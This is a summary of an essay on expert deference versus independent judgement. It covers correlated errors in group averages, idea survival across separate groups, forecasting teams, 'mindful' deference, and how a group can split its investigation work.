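Deferring to the expert makes each amateur more accurate but makes the group's average much less accurate. If a hundred amateurs form their own estimates and their errors are independent, the average is only about two years off. If all hundred defer, their average is the expert's date, which is ten years off. According to the essay, the accuracy of surveys and prediction markets is likewise limited by how independent their participants are.

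But the group loses its advantage if the amateurs tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.25, the average of a hundred estimates is again about ten years off, no better than the expert's. Independent estimates therefore help most when people have different training or data, and help little when everyone has read the same few things.

Independence also keeps bad ideas alive. In the example with five separate groups, an unsound idea has a 90 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one of them, compared with 37 per cent for a single group. A sound idea has a 99 per cent chance of surviving in at least one group, instead of 63. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much is lost by pursuing a bad idea and how much is gained from a good one. It looks attractive for cheap theoretical work that might lead to a cure, and much less so for a treatment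 that five hospitals are already giving to patients.

Talking does not always lead to copying. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament did better in teams, where they could share their reasons. Moving the combined probability from such tournaments closer to 0 or 100 per cent also often improves the forecast. If forecasters had mostly been counting the same evidence twice, the combined probability would already have been too extreme.

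People can get some of the benefits of both deference and independent judgement by acting on an expert's estimate but reporting their own alongside it. An amateur can plan her life around the date an expert predicts and still tell a survey what she thought before she heard it. The essay recommends "mindful" deference, which involves learning enough of the arguments to choose whom to trust, since there is no neutral way to pick an expert.

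This works less well for the choice of what to research, because others can see what a researcher works on and a researcher usually has only one career. Large projects also need people who will carry out a plan they privately doubt. These people can record their doubts and still do the work, but colleagues elsewhere will mostly notice the work.

Nobody has to investigate everything, though. If twenty people face twenty questions, full independence requires 400 investigations. If each person investigates three questions and defers on the other seventeen, sixty investigations can give every question three separate checks. Benson-Tilsen leaves open how a group should divide this work, which is often worthwhile for the group but not for any one person. The arrangement also fails if all twenty people choose the same three questions.
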